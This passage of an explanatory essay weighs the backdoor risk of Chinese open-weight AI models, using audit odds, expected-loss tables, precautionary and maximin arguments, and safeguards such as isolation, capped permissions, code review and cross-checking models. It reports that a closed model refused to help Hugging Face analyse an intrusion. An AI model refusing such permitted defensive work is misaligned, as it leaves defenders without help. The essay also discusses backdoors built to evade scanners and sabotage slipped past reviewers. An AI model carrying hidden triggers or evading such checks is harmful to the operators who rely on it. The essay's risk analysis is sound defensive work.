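The threshold can be calculated from odds, meaning the probability that a model is compromised divided by the probability that it is clean. A flag multiplies the odds by *d*/*f*, which is 12 here, and a clean audit multiplies them by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), or about 0.42. Dividing 12 by 0.42 gives about 28.5, so origin outweighs the audit only if the prior odds for the model that passed are more than 28.5 times those for the flagged model. If they are only ten times as high, the buyer should go by the audit result. For an audit that catches 95% of compromised models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, the threshold rises to about 1,900. A buyer should investigate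 a flag before choosing either model, because a reproducible trigger would settle whether the flagged model is compromised.

The empirical position therefore holds only if audits catch most compromised models or if sources differ little in risk. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* takes that position and cites an analysis of DeepSeek-R1 by the security firm HiddenLayer, which found no country-specific backdoor. That finding should lower a buyer's estimate of the risk, but nobody can say by how much without knowing what share of planted backdoors HiddenLayer's method would catch. The House chairmen also lack numbers to support their position, because the known cases of tampering don't establish how common it is.

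Origin may also affect the detection rate. A state with skilled engineers would try to build a backdoor that known scanners miss. If the audit in the example caught only 10% of such backdoors, a clean result would lower the probability of a backdoor only from 1% to 0.95%. An average detection rate of 60% could also mean that the audit catches every crude backdoor and no sophisticated ones. Repeating the audit would then add no information, because any remaining backdoor would be the kind it always misses.

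### Why the answer depends on the use

A 0.42% chance of compromise may be acceptable for one task and much too high for another. The expected loss is the probability of a compromise multiplied by what it would cost. At 0.42%, that is about $0.42 million if a compromise would cost the buyer $100 million, and about $42 million if it would cost $10 billion. The buyer should compare the expected loss with the cost of going without the model. If the next-best model costs $2 million more over the same period and carries a negligible risk, switching to it is worth the extra cost in the second case but not in the first.

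| | Customer support | Power-grid control |
|---|---|---|
| Possible loss | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Expected loss after a clean audit, with a 1% prior | $0.42 million | $42 million |
| Extra cost of the next-best model | $2 million | $2 million |
| Prior above which the next-best model is worth its price | 4.6% | 0.05% |

The last row matters because nobody knows the true prior. Anyone who puts it between 0.05% and 4.6% should use the model for customer support and keep it away from the grid. People whose estimates differ by up to a factor of 90 can therefore agree on both decisions. The exact limits depend on the invented costs.

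IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of China's Qwen models on servers in the United States for customer support. The models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. A bad summary would usually do limited harm, though a leak of guests' messages could be expensive. Uren says American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when companies buy access online, but notes that the House committees did not evaluate the cost of self-hosting.

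A model that controls a power grid or a weapon could kill people, and a buyer may reasonably refuse to put a monetary value on those deaths. Such a model probably also has a higher prior chance of containing a backdoor, because an attacker who risks exposure by planting one has more reason to target a power company than a holiday-rental firm.

The comparison also has to include the alternative model's risk. If the American model were just as likely to be compromised, the extra $2 million would buy no protection from backdoors. An origin rule is worth its cost only to the extent that it moves buyers to safer models.

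It can be reasonable to accept a higher expected loss to avoid a small chance of a very large one. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a choice between a certain loss of $20 and a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble has a slightly lower expected loss, $19.80, but most people would accept the certain loss, for the same reason they buy insurance. A power company could likewise pay more than $42 million to avoid a 0.42% chance of losing $10 billion, especially if that loss would bankrupt it.

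A company may also leave out of its calculation the losses that other people would bear. A blackout can cost a utility's customers far more than it costs the utility. If thousands of companies each accept a small risk from the same model, one backdoor could harm all of them at once. These are good reasons for a government to regulate some private uses.

The chairmen's proposals only partly match restrictions to the stakes, because they would also exclude Chinese models from federal contract work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A rule for all contract work is easier to enforce than a separate judgement about each task, but it would exclude many harmless uses, such as spell-checking a brochure.

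Finally, a Chinese model carries a legal risk that no audit can reduce. A company that builds on one may have to remove it if the government bans it, even if the weights are clean. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Officials can also discourage use without a ban. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reports that Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted officials would create enough regulatory risk to make regulated companies back off. A company can sensibly avoid a Chinese model for this reason, but its decision is not evidence that the model is unsafe.

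### Deciding without known probabilities

Some people would reject these calculations because the prior is a guess. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes risk, where people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they know the possible outcomes but not how likely each one is. Hidden backdoors are closer to uncertainty.

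The precautionary principle is a family of rules for such cases. A weak version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, holds that governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A stronger version, in the Wingspread statement that a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

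Sunstein accepts the weak versions, since no sensible government waits for proof of harm before it acts. He objects to a strong version that would require regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", because regulating and not regulating both create possible risks. For example, a ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Long drug trials protect patients from dangerous medicines but also deprive them of useful ones.

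The law professor Noah Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, calls that definition a caricature. In his version, regulators by default restrict an activity that poses a serious threat, unless its proponent meets a safety standard set in legislation. The proponent does not have to prove zero risk, and the restriction can be a warning or a partial prohibition instead of a ban. American regulators already treat new drugs and pesticides this way. Sachs also points out that licensing reduces the number of doctors, which may lead to deaths where doctors are scarce, yet legislatures are able to weigh that against the danger of untrained surgeons.

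According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other defenders similarly argue that Sunstein's objection assumes that any risk triggers the precautionary principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions of the principle require a serious threat, and in many historical cases one side's risks were plainly larger. These replies rebut the charge that the principle leads to paralysis, but they also require its users to compare the dangers on both sides, which is most of what Sunstein wanted.

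Sachs's approach is harder to apply to AI models than to drugs, because a drug company can run trials on its own product, while Airbnb cannot inspect Alibaba's training data. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid nothing to the Chinese developers, who therefore have little commercial reason to produce evidence for American regulators. The hosting order that the White House considered included a guarantee of security that no existing audit could support, so the order would have worked much like a ban.

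The cybersecurity writer Matthew Rosenquist argues in *To Ban or Not Ban Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* that those who want restrictions should have to show that a rule avoids meaningful risk without undermining American innovation. The evidence is too thin for either side to prove its case easily, so the outcome would largely depend on who bears the burden of proof. A regulator could instead ask for something easier to demonstrate. For example, a utility could not prove that a model has no backdoor, but it might be able to show that a compromised model could not shut down the grid.

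Maximin is a decision rule that needs no probabilities. It tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Without further conditions, the rule is far too cautious. A company facing a possible $100 million loss in customer support would have to pay $99 million more for a safe alternative, however unlikely the loss. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

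- nobody has reliable estimates of how likely the outcomes are;
- the decision-makers care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the rejected options could lead to an unacceptable outcome;
- the threat is realistic.

Grid control plausibly meets all four conditions. Cheaper tokens matter little to a utility compared with a national blackout, and researchers have shown that backdoors are possible. Customer support fails the second condition because the savings are the main reason to use the model, and it usually fails the third because most companies could survive the losses.

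However, maximin gives no reason to prefer an American model to a Chinese one. Either could contain a backdoor, so the worst outcome is the same. Origin affects only the probability of that outcome, which maximin ignores. A utility that followed the rule strictly would not let any AI model control the grid directly. To single out Chinese models, the precautionary side has to claim that they are more likely to be compromised, even if it cannot say by how much.

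### Risks that a ban could create

Sunstein's objection applies to a general ban, which could replace one supply-chain risk with others. In their July letter, the startups warned that losing access to Chinese models would entrench the largest suppliers and narrow everyone else's choices. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. In an article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, JP Schnapper-Casteras quotes the letter and argues that the government can decline to buy Chinese models without stopping private companies from running them. He works for a venture capital firm that invests in AI, and the startups want cheap models, so both have an interest in the outcome. But the concern about dependence is sound. If most companies relied on two or three American models, a flaw in one would affect more companies,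 and they would have fewer replacements if a supplier withdrew its model.

A ban could also weaken defences against hackers. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, after a closed American model refused to help it analyse an intrusion. Defenders need a capable model that they can run themselves and will work with malicious code. That model does not have to be Chinese, and a ban would still leave American open-weight models such as Nvidia's. Lawmakers could also exempt defensive security work. The incident is therefore a strong argument against a ban without exceptions, but a weaker one against a carefully written rule.

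Companies might also move to worse hosts. Ball warned that scaring big cloud companies away from Chinese models would "just drive startups to sketchier providers". A careless or dishonest host could read its customers' prompts or alter the weights, so a rule meant to improve security could leave some users more exposed.

The size of these side effects depends on how much a rule covers. Keeping Chinese models out of grid control would hardly reduce competition or send startups to dubious hosts. In July the White House reportedly preferred banning specific models to a general ban (The Decoder, *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*). Banning specific models would disrupt fewer users, but officials would have to review each new release, and developers replace their models every few months.

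### Limiting the damage whoever built the model

A buyer can also use safeguards to limit the harm a compromised model could do. The expected loss is then the probability of compromise, multiplied by the chance that the safeguards fail and the cost if they do. If safeguards stopped nine in ten attacks in the grid example, the expected loss would fall from $42 million to $4.2 million, which is still more than the $2 million saving. Safeguards cost money, but they also protect against accidental faults, hijacking and backdoors in American models.

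According to Uren, DoorDash treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as potentially unsafe, accepts only secure file formats, and uses several overlapping protections. Uren takes this as a sign that companies already plan for hidden flaws. The policy is sensible for a model from any country, but the company's description of it is not evidence of how well the protections work.

Isolation helps prevent a model from sending out secrets, but it is least useful for the most dangerous jobs, such as controlling a power station, because the model has to be connected to the equipment it controls. Engineers can reduce that danger by letting the model recommend actions while a person or a simple, separately tested program decides whether to carry them out.

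**Limited permissions** have to cap the total as well as each action. A compromised support assistant that handles 80,000 exchanges a day could still give away $4 million daily under a limit of $50 per refund.

**Code review** can catch flawed programs, which isolation cannot stop. If a model plants 20 flaws and reviewers have an independent 90% chance of catching each one, they have only about a 12% chance of catching all 20, and an attacker may need just one. But they would almost certainly catch several, which could reveal a pattern if they keep records and do not dismiss each flaw as an ordinary mistake. Review is therefore better at detecting a model that sabotages programs often than at preventing a single act of sabotage.

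**Models from different sources** can check each other's work. If two models each have a 1% chance of being compromised, and the chances are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.01%. A company gets this protection only if both models must approve an action. If it just divides work between them, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to about 2%, although each can damage only its own share. Models sold under different brands may also not be independent. Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5, for example, share a base, so a backdoor in that base could affect both.

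Using several sources also protects a company if it loses a supplier. Chinmayi Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that Huawei's power abroad came from customers' dependence on it, and notes that no one has publicly confirmed a case of a Huawei backdoor used for state espionage. She sees the same danger in AI, where a country can keep the weights it has downloaded but may come to depend on the developer's next release. Southeast Asia's leading regional models mix American and Chinese bases as a hedge. This makes it easier to leave a supplier, though it does not remove a backdoor from either base. A company can get a similar benefit by keeping a second model tested and ready in case the first is banned or found to have a backdoor.
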